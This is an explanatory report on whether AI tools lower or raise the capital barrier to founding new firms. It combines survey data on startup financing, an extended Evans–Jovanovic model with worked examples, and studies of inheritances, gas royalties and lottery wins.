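# Will AI Lower or Raise the Capital Barrier to Founding New Firms?

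## Startup capital, its sources, and the AI inputs a new firm can buy

Founding a firm usually costs money before the firm earns any. A founder may need a licence, a van or a lease, and then has to pay bills while customers are few. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether people without wealth stay out of business ownership because they cannot raise that money. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the dispute because it can lower or raise the amount a founder needs. Software that drafts contracts, writes code and answers customers can lower it by doing work that founders used to hire people to do. But a founder who wants to build AI, not just subscribe to it, takes on costs that few new firms faced before.

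AI's net effect on startup capital depends on the firm. A bookkeeper who works alone can pay for a chatbot subscription and perhaps do without a part-time assistant. A restaurant with ten staff still needs a kitchen, even if AI helps with its menus and accounts. A software company may build its product on a model that a larger company trained, and pay for each use. A company that trains a large model itself needs specialised chips, data and researchers before it has anything to sell. An average effect across these firms would not describe any of them well, and evidence about restaurants applies poorly to model developers.

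Most of the official figures on new firms are American, and US statistics separate employer firms, which have paid staff, from nonemployer firms, which have none and are typically one person working for themselves. The country had 29.8 million nonemployer firms in 2022 and 6.4 million small firms with employees, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy.

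### The parts of startup capital

Startup capital is the money a firm needs to open and to survive until its revenue covers its costs. Part of it pays for setup, such as registration, licences, legal advice, a website and a first version of the product. Most setup spending is sunk, meaning the founder cannot recover it if the firm closes. Another part buys equipment and stock, such as ovens, vans or a shop's first goods. These have some resale value, so a lender can accept them as collateral, an asset to take if the borrower does not repay. The rest covers the monthly shortfall between what the firm pays out and what it takes in, until the firm breaks even.

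The shortfall is easy to underestimate. Suppose a firm's costs are $8,000 a month and its revenue starts at zero and grows by $1,000 a month. It is $8,000 short in January, $7,000 short in February, and so on down to $1,000 in August, for a total of $36,000. With monthly costs *c* and monthly revenue growth *g* (and *c* a multiple of *g*), the total is *c*(*c* + *g*)/(2*g*), so it rises almost with the square of costs. If AI tools cut monthly costs by a quarter, to $6,000, the shortfall falls by more than 40 percent, to $21,000. But if the same tools also help rivals open, and the firm's revenue grows by only $500 a month, the shortfall is $39,000, more than it was without the tools.

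Young firms spend a long time without making a profit. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2024 Report on Startup Firms* covers small firms up to two years old, surveyed in late 2023. Only 25 percent of those with employees and 21 percent of those without had operated at a profit in 2022, compared with 52 and 40 percent of older firms. More than 70 percent of the young firms that ran into financial trouble drew on the owner's personal funds. The survey did not use a random sample, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding of a wide gap between young and old firms.

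Some firms still need cash after their early years. Among employer firms of all ages that answered a question about financing, 62 percent had used it to cover operating expenses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Money and Being Your Own Boss Are Top Motivators* (2025). Firms with professional investors can deliberately run at a loss for years. Such a firm typically sells its first shares in a pre-seed or seed round and then raises a larger "Series A" round. The median wait between seed and Series A reached 2.1 years in 2024, according to the fiscal 2025 *Staff Report* from the small-business office of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission.

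### How much new firms start with

Good recent figures on the amount of startup capital firms use are scarce. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Small Business Finance Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) reports that 47 percent of employer firms and 17 percent of nonemployer firms used more than $25,000 of startup capital, but these figures probably measure what firms of all ages owed at the time of the survey. The table behind them is headed "start-up debt" and has a row for firms with no debt. That row includes 29 percent of employer firms, close to the 28 percent that the same document gives for employer firms with no debt outstanding. The figures also leave out the owner's savings, the most common source of startup capital.

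Better evidence on how much capital new firms start with is older. McManus (2017), in *Dissecting Access to Capital*, reported that most new employer firms started with less than $50,000 and that 12 percent used more than $250,000. According to an SBA finance sheet reposted by the Newport Chamber, a local business association, 11.3 percent of new employer firms used no capital. The SBA Office of Advocacy found in Census data for 2017 that about 41 percent of women who owned employer firms started with less than $10,000.

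*Small Dollars, Big Impact* provides more recent figures from the payroll company Gusto's own survey. Half of the small business owners who contributed personal assets put in $10,000 or less, while only 15 percent of those who secured outside finance raised that little. Together, the figures suggest that most American firms open with roughly the price of a car, and that a minority needs several times more. These estimates are rough, especially for nonemployer firms.

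### Where the money comes from

The evidence on sources is newer. *Start-Up Capital for U.S. Business Ventures* (Brummet and Johnson, 2024) analysed a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that included 3,894 current owners who had needed start-up funds. The table gives the percentage of those owners who applied to each source, the percentage who received anything from it, and the source's share of all dollars raised.

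| Source | Applied (%) | Received any (%) | Share of all dollars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal or family assets | – | 83.1 | 35 |
| Personal credit card, carrying a balance | – | 24.5 | 8 |
| Business credit card, carrying a balance | 37.3 | 16.3 | 20 |
| Bank business loan | 34.0 | 13.5 | 1 |
| Government-guaranteed loan | 31.0 | 12.7 | 10 |
| Government loan | 25.0 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Loan from family or friends | 29.7 | 6.4 | 4 |
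| Venture capital | 24.3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Grant | 25.9 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Crowdfunding | 20.5 | 2.2 | 6 |

Nearly all of these owners use savings, but savings make up only about a third of the money. Credit cards supply 28 percent, more than banks and government lenders combined. Cards are an expensive way to borrow, but they rarely require collateral. About a quarter of the owners applied for venture capital, which funds invest in return for shares, and roughly one in six applicants received any.

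The dollar figures may be unreliable. Bank loans went to 13.5 percent of owners but account for 1 percent of the money, while crowdfunding went to 2.2 percent of owners and accounts for 6 percent. A few large or mistaken answers may explain this odd result. The survey also covered only current business owners, so the table leaves out founders who ran out of money and closed.

Earlier surveys show the same broad pattern. Three-quarters of the new firms that McManus described used personal or family savings, and 12 percent had a business loan. Brown, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Financing, Ownership, and Performance*, linked Census surveys of owners to employment records and followed firms through their first two years, weighting each by its number of employees. The share with a bank loan at startup fell from about 34 percent in 2002 to near 20 percent by 2012 and stayed there. The share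 with a home equity loan, secured by the owner's house, fell from about 15 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2017. The share with outside investors stayed at around 8 percent throughout.

Founders were already borrowing less from banks and against their homes years before ChatGPT. The data cannot show why. Founders may have needed less, or lenders may have offered less, and, as Brown and colleagues point out, there is no record of firms that were never founded because people lacked the money to start them.

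### Capital requirement and liquidity constraint

The capital requirement is how much startup capital a given kind of firm needs, whoever founds it. A liquidity constraint is a person's inability to raise enough capital, from savings or borrowing, to start a worthwhile firm. Arguments about AI and entry often conflate the two, although one can change without the other.

A high capital requirement doesn't keep founders out if lenders or investors supply the money. SEC staff put a typical seed round at $1 million to $5 million, far more than most people have saved, yet every year people without such savings start firms that need this much. Raising the money is difficult, and a round of $3 million to $4 million can mean contacting more than 200 investors and holding 60 first meetings to get one or two workable offers. A founder who cannot reach those investors is constrained even though the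 market as a whole has plenty of capital.

Even a low capital requirement can exclude someone with no savings and bad credit. Among the would-be founders in Brummet and Johnson's study who had not asked a bank for money, 47 percent gave poor credit as a reason and 38 percent expected a refusal. The Federal Reserve Banks found that only 29 percent of young nonemployer firms that applied for financing received the full amount they sought, against 43 percent of young employer firms. Some refusals are sound judgement and not evidence of a liquidity constraint, which in the strict sense requires that the firm be worth founding. Lenders know that about a third of new employer establishments close within two years, going by the SBA Office of Advocacy's averages for 1994 to 2022.

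Hurst and Lusardi (2002), in *Liquidity Constraints, Wealth Accumulation and Entrepreneurship*, argued that liquidity constraints can have a large effect on the number of entrepreneurs only if starting a firm takes a lot of capital. If most firms open on modest sums, then AI that makes those sums smaller may let in fewer people than its advocates expect. Suppose AI cuts the requirement for some kind of firm from $40,000 to $20,000. People who can raise $40,000 save money, but they could have entered anyway. People who can raise only $5,000 still can't enter. The new entrants will come from those who can raise between $20,000 and $40,000, and how many of them there are is an empirical question.

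Surveys do not settle whether lack of capital stops people from starting businesses. Gallup's *Scaling to One Million* (2025) reports that 45 percent of 6,654 American workers without a business chose lack of capital when asked why they had not started one, making it the most common answer. Yet only 10 percent of business owners had sought capital in 2023. Among owners who had not, 47 percent did not want debt and 45 percent could meet their expenses without outside money. But owners had already managed to start a business, so their answers are weak evidence about what stops others. The non-owners' answers are not much stronger evidence. Even among those who had never seriously considered starting a business, 35 percent named lack of capital, which suggests that some chose it simply because it came easily to mind.

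### The AI inputs

A **foundation model** is a large AI model that a developer trains once, at high cost, and that people then use for many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. Most founders will pay for access to one rather than own it, either through a monthly subscription or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers.

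**Training** builds a model by feeding it very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The developer pays for all of this before any customer can use the model. A firm can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on specialised data and costs far less.

**Inference** is the use of a model after it has been trained, such as when a chatbot answers a customer's question. Each use costs money, so the expense grows with use and adds to a new firm's monthly costs but very little to its setup costs.

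Suppliers bill for language models by the **token**, a unit of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. They usually charge different rates for input and output. A 300-word email and a 150-word reply come to about 600 tokens, so 10,000 such exchanges a month total about six million. An AI assistant handling them would use more, because each request normally also includes the firm's standing instructions and any earlier messages.

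**Compute** is the processing power used to train and run AI models, mostly on specialised chips. A firm can buy the chips as equipment or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. Renting lets it open with less money but adds to its monthly costs, and over several years of heavy use it may cost more than buying.

An **open-weight model** has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone may download and run. The developer often charges nothing for the download, although the licence may set conditions. A firm that runs one still needs compute and someone who can keep the model working.

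### Four kinds of firm

A nonemployer business that uses AI tools buys little AI beyond subscriptions. It usually needs little capital, and the founder's unpaid months of work may be the largest part of that. The SBA Office of Advocacy counts 86.7 percent of nonemployer firms as sole proprietorships, in which the owner and the business are legally the same person, so a business loan is in effect a personal one. Nonemployer firms therefore rely more on their owners' money. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms*, 64 percent used the owner's personal funds to deal with financial challenges, compared with 54 percent of employer firms.

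Employer firms that use AI tools, such as restaurants, clinics and building contractors, still have to pay wages and often need premises and machinery that software can't replace. If AI lowers their capital requirements, it will mostly be by reducing payroll in the months when revenue falls short of costs. Only 8.2 percent of businesses with fewer than five employees used AI between September 2024 and August 2025, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, though the share has very likely risen since.

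A firm selling a product built on someone else's model, such as a program that summarises medical notes, pays its supplier for tokens instead of paying to train a model. Most of its setup cost is product development. Each new customer adds inference costs as well as revenue, whereas older software businesses could serve one more user for almost nothing. SEC staff put a typical pre-seed round at $50,000 to $250,000, a rough guide to what software startups in general raise to build a prototype.

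A firm that trains models has to pay for compute, data and scarce researchers before it can earn anything, and much of that spending is unrecoverable if its model turns out worse than its rivals'. The boundary between training a model and using one is not sharp. A small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on legal documents is technically training, but its costs are much closer to those of the firm summarising medical notes than to those of a developer starting from nothing.

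## How a founder's wealth can decide whether a firm starts

Startup costs, limits on borrowing, or a job that pays nearly as well can keep a person without savings from starting a firm. *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints* (Evans and Jovanovic, 1989) combines all three in a model that later researchers have kept testing and disputing. Evans and Jovanovic wanted to settle a disagreement between two early twentieth-century economists. Joseph Schumpeter held that modern capital markets usually let an entrepreneur find someone else to put up the money and bear the risk. Frank Knight thought that lenders supply too little, so founders must finance themselves and bear the risk of failure.

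### The Evans–Jovanovic model

A person chooses between a job that pays a wage *w* and a business of their own. The business turns capital *k* into output worth θ*k*^α, where θ is the person's ability as an entrepreneur, which they know in advance, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the returns to capital diminish. With α = 0.5, four times the capital produces twice the output. Luck raises or lowers output, but founders in the model care only about the average.

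The person starts with wealth *z*. The gross interest rate *r* is one plus the interest rate, so it is 1.1 when interest is 10 percent, and it applies to both loans and savings. A founder ends up with θ*k*^α + *r*(*z* − *k*). If the business uses more capital than the founder owns, the second term is negative and represents the loan repayment. An employee ends up with *w* + *rz*. The term *rz* appears on both sides and cancels, so the business is the better choice when

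θ*k*^α − *rk* > *w*.

If people could borrow freely, a rich person and a poor person with the same ability and the same job offer would make the same choice about whether to start a firm.

The ideal amount of capital, *K*, doesn't depend on wealth either. One more dollar of capital adds αθ*k*^(α−1) to output and costs *r*, so a founder gains by investing until the two are equal. Solving for capital gives

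*K* = (αθ/*r*)^(1/(1−α)).

Wealth matters only because borrowing has a limit. In the model, lenders let a founder control total capital of at most λ*z*, where λ is at least 1. If λ = 1 the founder can't borrow at all, which is Knight's view in its purest form, and if λ is infinite there is no limit, which is Schumpeter's. A founder is constrained when *K* is greater than λ*z*, or equivalently when

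θ > (*r*/α)(λ*z*)^(1−α).

At any given level of wealth, the limit on capital constrains the most able people first, because they have the most use for capital. A constrained founder invests everything available, λ*z*, and starts the business if θ(λ*z*)^α − *r*λ*z* is more than the wage. Some people who don't start a business would have done so if they had more money. Others start a firm that is smaller than would be most profitable.

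Cressy and Bonnet (2016) found in *An encompassing model & test of the Evans-Jovanovic credit constraints hypothesis* that French banks considered a new firm's chances of survival as well as its collateral. A capable founder with few assets can therefore sometimes borrow more than a fixed multiple of those assets would allow.

### What Evans and Jovanovic found

Evans and Jovanovic fitted the model to 1,443 white American men who had jobs in 1976, when they were 24 to 34. By 1978, 59 of them had become self-employed. The estimate of λ was 1.44, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.31 to 1.59, so a man with $10,000 could put up to about $14,400 into a business. The estimate of α was 0.22, meaning that 10 percent more capital raised business earnings by about 2.2 percent.

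These figures assume that ability and wealth are unrelated. When Evans and Jovanovic allowed the two to be correlated, they estimated λ at 1.73 and α at 0.39, and wealthier men appeared to be slightly worse entrepreneurs. But that version implied that removing the borrowing limit would multiply entry by six, which they considered implausible. In both versions, λ is far closer to Knight's value than to Schumpeter's.

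The model estimated a 3.75 percent chance that over the two years a person would become an entrepreneur with less capital than he wanted, and a 0.06 percent chance that he would become one with all the capital he wanted. Almost every predicted founder was therefore short of capital. Without the borrowing limit, the entry rate would have risen from 3.81 to 5.11 percent, or by about a third. That increase is probably too large, since Evans and Jovanovic held the rewards of entrepreneurship fixed and noted that more entrants would reduce them.

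A constrained founder could still be only slightly short of capital, though. A man with ability two standard deviations above the mean wanted $8,603 of capital, in 1976 dollars. With $5,927 in assets, the typical amount among those who entered, he could raise all but $68 of it. With $3,717, he was $3,250 short. Evans and Jovanovic roughly estimated that people who never started a firm accounted for about $2.6 billion of the $2.7 billion in investment lost to the borrowing limit each year. They assumed that everyone who stayed out would have invested the full $8,603.

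They also checked whether wealth was just a stand-in for talent. Men with 10 percent more initial wealth earned about 1.4 percent more from self-employment in 1978, but the link had disappeared by 1981. That pattern fits a borrowing limit, which founders should outgrow if they reinvest their profits, better than a talent advantage, which should last. However, only 37 men were left in the 1981 comparison, and its margin of error is wide enough to include the 1978 effect.

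The evidence comes from very small firms, mostly one man working for himself. Only 20 percent of the men who switched to self-employment had incorporated. The study also lost about half of its original sample to missing answers and dropouts, and Evans and Jovanovic regarded their estimates "merely as suggestive" of what better research might find. The estimates are not a direct guide to software firms with outside investors, let alone firms that train AI models.

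### Adding a setup cost

In the original model every dollar of capital is productive, so nothing has to be paid before the firm can open. Most firms do have such costs, and they are what AI is most likely to change. Suppose, then, that a founder must first pay a setup cost *F*. The founder now has to raise *k* + *F* within the same limit λ*z*, and starts the business if

θ*k*^α − *r*(*k* + *F*) > *w*.

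The ideal amount of productive capital doesn't change.

In this example, a founder has a job offer of $30,000, with α = 0.5, θ = 440, *r* = 1.1 and λ = 1.5. The numbers are illustrative, although λ is close to the estimate above. Ideal capital is (0.5 × 440/1.1)², or $40,000. It produces $88,000 and costs $44,000 with interest, leaving $44,000 before setup. If the setup cost *F* is $10,000, or $11,000 with interest, the founder keeps $33,000, which is $3,000 more than the job pays.

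A smaller firm can still be worth starting. To beat the job, it must earn $41,000 after paying for its productive capital, enough to cover the wage and the setup cost. That takes about $21,800 of productive capital. Adding the $10,000 for setup and dividing by 1.5 gives the wealth a founder needs to enter, about $21,200.

If AI tools cut the setup cost to $2,000, the firm has to earn only $32,200, which takes about $9,300 of productive capital, and the entry threshold falls to about $7,500.

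The setup cost fell by $8,000 and the wealth threshold by $13,700. About $5,300 of the drop in the threshold is direct, because the founder has $8,000 less to raise and each dollar of wealth supports $1.50 of finance. The other $8,400 comes from being able to start smaller. With $8,800 less to earn back, the firm can be worthwhile with $12,500 less productive capital, because each dollar of that capital was adding only about 70 cents after its own cost.

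The effect is larger still if lenders refuse to finance setup costs, which are mostly sunk. If the founder pays *F* from savings and borrows only against what is left, the thresholds are about $24,600 and $8,200.

AI may also make a founder more productive. If θ rises by half, to 660, and the setup cost stays at $2,000, a firm with only $2,900 of productive capital leaves its founder better off than the job would, so the entry threshold drops to about $3,200. But capital also earns more under a more productive founder, so ideal capital rises to (0.5 × 660/1.1)², or $90,000. A founder now needs about $61,300 of wealth to reach it, up from $28,000.

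| θ | Setup cost | Wealth needed to enter | Wealth needed for ideal size | Founder's income at ideal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | $10,000 | $21,200 | $33,300 | $33,000 |
| 440 | $2,000 | $7,500 | $28,000 | $41,800 |
| 660 | $2,000 | $3,200 | $61,300 | $96,800 |

So AI can let more people start firms while leaving more of those firms below their ideal size. Suppose a founder has $10,000 of wealth and faces a setup cost of $2,000. Before the rise in productivity, the firm earns $33,700, about $8,100 less than it would at its ideal size. Afterwards it earns $58,800, but that is $38,000 less than at its ideal size. A founder with enough money to reach the ideal size gains more than twice as much from the rise in productivity.

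Ideal capital rises less when the business relies less on capital. If α is 0.22, as Evans and Jovanovic estimated, the same increase in θ raises ideal capital by about 68 percent instead of 125 percent. The increase could be even smaller for a bookkeeper who needs little beyond a laptop, or if AI mainly replaces things the founder would have spent capital on.

Other changes can undo some of the gain. If the same tools bring in competitors who push prices down, θ falls for everyone. With a setup cost of $2,000, a drop in θ from 440 to 400 raises the entry threshold from $7,500 to about $11,000. A higher setup cost also discourages entry, and a firm that must pay for its own model could face one. In the example, once *F* passes about $12,700, the founder would earn more from the job than from the firm even at its ideal size, so more wealth wouldn't help. Founders who train large models rely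 on outside investors, so a limit based on their own savings describes their problem poorly.

The wage a founder could earn elsewhere matters as much as anything about the business. If *F* is $10,000 and the job offer falls from $30,000 to $24,000, the entry threshold falls from $21,200 to about $14,700, even though the firm costs the same. For this reason, Fairlie and Krashinsky (2012), in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship Revisited*, argued that people who have lost a job should be studied separately. In their American data from the 1980s, about 9 percent of job losers entered self-employment within a year, compared with under 3 percent of other workers, even though the job losers had less wealth on average. If AI costs people their jobs, some will start firms because their alternatives have got worse, so a rise in new firms would not by itself show that the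 capital barrier had fallen.

### Wealth may make risk easier to bear

Evans and Jovanovic assumed that founders don't mind risk. Cressy (2000) dropped that assumption in *Credit Rationing or Entrepreneurial Risk Aversion?* and got the same link between wealth and entry without needing a limit on borrowing. Bonilla and Vergara (2013) set out the argument in a comment with the same main title. A founder borrows, invests and gets either a low or a high return. If people become more willing to take a gamble of a given size as they get richer (decreasing absolute risk aversion), wealthier people invest more, and more of them choose business over a job.

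A person's savings can decide whether they start a business even if it needs no startup capital. Suppose a job pays $30,000 for certain, while the business is equally likely to pay $60,000 or $10,000, an average of $35,000. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of a person's total money, a standard assumption under which losing a tenth of it hurts rich and poor equally, only people with more than $30,000 in savings will start the business. Someone with exactly $30,000 would end up with $60,000 by taking the job, or either $90,000 or $40,000 by starting the business, and these choices tie because 90 × 40 equals 60 × 60. A loan would not change the minds of people with smaller savings, since they would have to repay it even if the business did badly.

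If AI tools make setup cheaper and so add $2,000 to both outcomes, the threshold falls here too, to about $11,100. Both explanations therefore predict more entry when setup costs fall.

Newman (2007) showed in *Risk-Bearing and Entrepreneurship* that Cressy's prediction may reverse if founders can pass some of their risk to others. Investors can't watch how hard a founder works, so they leave the founder's income partly dependent on results. An extra dollar means less to a rich founder, so a rich founder's income must vary more with results to keep the incentive strong. Under common assumptions about preferences, the rich then prefer safe wages, and the poor become entrepreneurs who employ them. Newman took this implausible result as evidence against explanations based on risk. The argument applies more to firms that can sell shares than to a typical shop or sole trader. Brown and colleagues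 found that few new employer firms have outside investors, and Cressy's prediction still holds where founders can't share risk.

Kan and Tsai (2006), in *Entrepreneurship and Risk Aversion*, tested Cressy's conjecture. They used a survey of American households that asked people whether they would take a job with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a third, and then varied the size of the cut. Among workers followed from 1995 to 1997, the more risk-averse were less likely to enter self-employment. Wealth still predicted entry after they accounted for risk aversion, and they concluded that Cressy's conjecture had no support.

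That conclusion doesn't follow, because the survey questions measure attitudes to proportional gains and losses, while Cressy's argument is about gambles of a fixed dollar size. In the example above, everyone would give the same answers to the survey, yet only those with savings start the business. Wealth would still have an effect after controlling for those answers, even though no one in the example faces a borrowing limit.

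### Data that could tell them apart

*Liquidity, Risk, and Occupational Choices* (Bianchi and Bobba, 2013) uses the timing of payments to separate two explanations for why people don't start firms: lack of cash and fear of failure. If people can't borrow against future income, money received now helps them pay startup costs, but money expected later doesn't. Money expected later does give them something to live on if the business fails, which makes the risk easier to accept. Entry should therefore respond more to current payments if lack of cash stops people, and more to future payments if fear of failure does.

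Progresa, a Mexican programme that made cash payments to poor rural households, began in 320 randomly chosen villages, while 186 others served as a comparison group. The payments raised the rate of entry into self-employment by 0.9 percentage points, or about 24 percent. The amounts varied with children's sex and school grade, so otherwise similar families expected different sums in the following months. Payments due in the next six months increased entry, but payments over the previous six months had no detectable effect. The programme's effects were largest in villages where self-employment income was most volatile. The new businesses included carpentry, handicrafts and domestic services, which need little capital, so a shortage of cash may matter more for firms that cost more to open.

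A French reform provided a more direct test of insurance. Previously, unemployed people who started a firm lost their remaining benefits, even if the firm failed. Under rules phased in from 2001, they kept the right to claim them for up to three years, and the benefit agency topped up low business income during that time. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) compared industries by the share of their new firms that were sole proprietorships, the kind that unemployed people tend to start. Firm creation grew 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the highest share than in the quarter with the lowest. The new firms were no more likely to fail.

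The top-ups also gave founders some income while revenue was low, which eases a cash shortage as well as risk. But Hombert and colleagues tested looser finance as an explanation for the increase and rejected it. Both studies suggest that fear of failure keeps many people from starting one-person businesses with modest costs. The founder's biggest stake in such a business may be the salary they give up, which cheaper software doesn't reduce.

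Offers of credit are another way to distinguish the explanations. A founder who lacks cash will take a loan on ordinary terms, while one who fears failure may well refuse it. Lottery prizes and other windfalls can show that wealth affects entry for reasons other than talent, but they are less useful for separating these two explanations because they both cover startup costs and reduce the harm from failure.

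## Wealth, inheritances and windfalls: do people with more money start more firms?

People with more money are more likely to start firms, but they also tend to differ from other people in ability, family background and willingness to take risks. To isolate the effect of money, researchers look for wealth that people gained for reasons other than these traits. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen (1994) studied inheritances and found that people were more likely to become entrepreneurs after receiving one.

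Their estimate was large. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) compared it with its own results for American lottery winners. In that rough comparison, an extra $100,000 of inherited wealth raised entry by 3.3 percentage points, when only about 3 percent of American workers become self-employed in a given year.

Some heirs receive a family business along with money, as Huang, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship*. These heirs become owners without paying any startup costs, so counting them exaggerates how much cash helps people start firms.

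### Hurst and Lusardi's challenge

Hurst and Lusardi (2004), in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*, questioned whether a lack of money keeps many Americans from starting businesses. They used the 1989 and 1994 waves of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey that follows the same American households.

Hurst and Lusardi found that the rate at which people started businesses was about the same from the bottom of the wealth distribution up to the 95th percentile and rose only above it. If a lack of startup capital held people back, we would expect nearly the opposite, with entry rising with wealth among those who have little and leveling off among those who can already pay. The richest 5 percent are the least likely to lack the modest sums that most firms open with, so something else probably explains the rise. They may find risk easier to bear,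 or treat running a business as a luxury.

Hurst and Lusardi also divided businesses by whether their industry needs a lot of starting capital or little. If a lack of money keeps people from starting firms, wealth should matter more in the high-capital industries, but they found no sign that it did. This weakens the case that AI will bring in many new founders by making firms cheaper to start.

Their most damaging finding was that people who would inherit only later were more likely to start a business, as were people who had already inherited. A worker who will inherit $100,000 in five years can't use that money to rent a shop today. If only cash mattered, that worker would be no more likely to open one than someone with the same savings and no inheritance coming. Since future heirs are more likely to start businesses, inheritances must also be a sign of something else, such as parents with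 business experience or useful contacts. People who have already inherited presumably share those advantages, so their higher entry rate doesn't measure the effect of cash alone.

The finding doesn't prove that cash has no effect. Some future heirs know they will inherit, and may worry less about failure or get a loan from their parents. Wealth would still matter then, but as insurance or family credit.

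In a 2002 working version of their paper, Hurst and Lusardi also reported that insurance settlements and gains on people's homes didn't predict business starts. Wealth also didn't predict entry among young, black or female households, which they considered more likely to face constraints. They concluded that borrowing constraints, even where they exist, do little to hold back the creation of most small American firms. Constraints could still hold back a minority of firms.

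### Separating people who lost their jobs

Fairlie and Krashinsky argued that the relationship between wealth and entry into self-employment looks flat because it combines people who had lost a job with people who hadn't. They used the 1984 and 1989 waves of the same survey, because the 1994 wave didn't ask about job loss. Their full sample of 10,077 people showed the same flat pattern. When they split it into 1,519 people who had lost a job and 8,558 who hadn't, entry generally rose with wealth in both groups.

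About 60 percent of the job losers were in the bottom 40 percent of the wealth distribution. They made up roughly 23 percent of the people in that band, compared with about 7 percent of those between the 80th and 95th percentiles. Because job losers enter self-employment at about three times the rate of other workers, this difference would make entry about one percentage point lower in the richer band even if wealth had no effect on anyone. A real positive effect of wealth of that size would therefore not show up in the combined figures.

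The evidence for the two rising lines is weak when wealth is measured as total assets. Only 363 people entered self-employment, and Fairlie and Krashinsky acknowledge that dropping a few of them can change the pattern. Below the 95th percentile, no difference between wealth bands within either group was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The result was clearer for home equity, the value of a house minus the mortgage. The survey recorded it almost every year, which gave 67,414 observations from 1979 to 1993. Among people who hadn't lost a job, the entry rate was 1.8 percent in the bottom fifth of home equity and 2.8 percent in the 80th to 95th percentiles. Among job losers, it was 5.7 percent in the bottom fifth and 12.4 percent in the 80th to 95th percentiles.

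When wealth is measured by home equity, entry rises with wealth in the combined sample too, so the flat line depends on the measure of wealth as well as on the mix of people. But people with a lot of home equity may also be steadier workers or have better connections. Fairlie and Krashinsky controlled for age, education, marital status and previous wages, but those controls can't remove every such difference. Splitting the sample also doesn't answer the finding about future inheritances. To do that, researchers need to study people who received money by luck.

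### Royalties from Texas gas

Drilling in the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas, brought unexpected payments to people who owned mineral rights there. Many had these rights because their families had once settled in the area, so the payments reached all 50 states and often went to people who didn't own the land. *Personal Wealth and Self-Employment* (Bellon, Cookson and colleagues, 2020) compares people who received more than $50,000 with similar people who received small payments or none.

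Self-employment was 51 percent higher among those who received large payments. Almost all of the increase came from people who already worked for themselves and did so for longer, rather than from employees leaving their jobs. They tended to go back to regular employment when the payments ran out. The effect was at least as large among people who could already borrow easily. Bellon and colleagues concluded that the money mostly helped people afford the pleasures of working for themselves.

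The published version, *Personal Wealth, Self-Employment, and Business Ownership* (Bellon, Cookson and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes self-employment from owning a business. Large windfalls raised business formation by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points but didn't draw people into self-employment. They kept people self-employed longer but didn't make business owners keep their firms longer. A study that counts only the self-employed could therefore miss new businesses. Sauer and Wilson, in *The Rise of Female Entrepreneurs*, also found that the choice of measure was critical in British data on inheritances.

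### Lottery winners in three countries

Golosov and colleagues used tax records to study Americans who won lotteries from 1999 to 2016. They compared winners with people who won later, so that everyone in the comparison played the lottery. Among people who had been employees two years before the win, an extra $100,000 in winnings raised the chance of earning up to $15,000 a year from self-employment by about 0.5 percentage points, or 14 percent. It had no effect on the chance of earning more than $15,000, roughly a year's full-time pay at the federal minimum wage.

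Self-employment rose by about 0.4 percentage points among lottery winners in the bottom quarter of incomes and 0.5 points among those in the top quarter. If a shortage of cash had been holding people back, poorer winners should have responded more. Golosov and colleagues suggest that many of the new self-employed were giving up some pay to be their own boss.

The data on winners would miss some successful firms. The measure of self-employment covers business, farm and partnership income, so an owner who incorporates and draws a salary would be counted as an employee. Winners also want to work less, and households cut their annual earnings by about $2.30 for every extra $100 of wealth. Some people who would have started an ambitious firm with a $100,000 loan may prefer an easier life after winning $100,000.

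d'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues (2025), in *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs*, could see incorporated firms. They matched winners in one Canadian province to tax records that identify who owns which company. Among winners aged 21 to 54, an extra $100,000 raised the share who owned an incorporated firm by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent. It raised ownership of unincorporated businesses by 1.4 points, a less certain result. The average prize was only about $13,000, so these figures scale up the effects of mostly smaller sums.

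Among winners aged 55 to 64, ownership of incorporated firms instead fell by 2.3 points per $100,000, and the firms they kept tended to shrink. Many used the money to retire. An average over all ages, like the American estimate, can hide opposite responses in different age groups.

Younger Canadian winners started more firms, but their incorporated firms had no more sales or profit than before and were no more likely to have employees. Their unincorporated businesses did earn more.

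Taiwanese data are the best evidence on firms that need a lot of capital, because some of the lottery prizes were very large. Huang and colleagues compared 2,789 households that won more than 1.5 million New Taiwan dollars, about US$50,000, with more than a million households that won small prizes. None owned a business three years before the win. The big prizes raised the share of households that owned a business by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2 percent. The effect appeared soon after the win and lasted at least the three years the study covers.

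Prizes raised business ownership by 2.3 points among households with little wealth, while the effect on wealthier households was too small to distinguish from zero. Prizes won in the recession years of 2007 to 2009 had about three times the effect of later ones, which would make sense if winners were using the money in place of bank credit.

Prizes of less than NT$30 million, about US$1 million, raised business ownership by about 1.2 percentage points, and the new businesses were unincorporated and in industries that need little capital. Prizes between NT$30 million and NT$100 million raised it by 10.2 points, and many of the new businesses were incorporated or in capital-heavy industries. Prizes above NT$100 million raised it by only 5.4 points. The average incorporated company in Taiwan had about NT$32 million of capital, compared with NT$2 million for an unincorporated business, so Huang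 and colleagues argue that the effect stops growing once winners can afford to incorporate.

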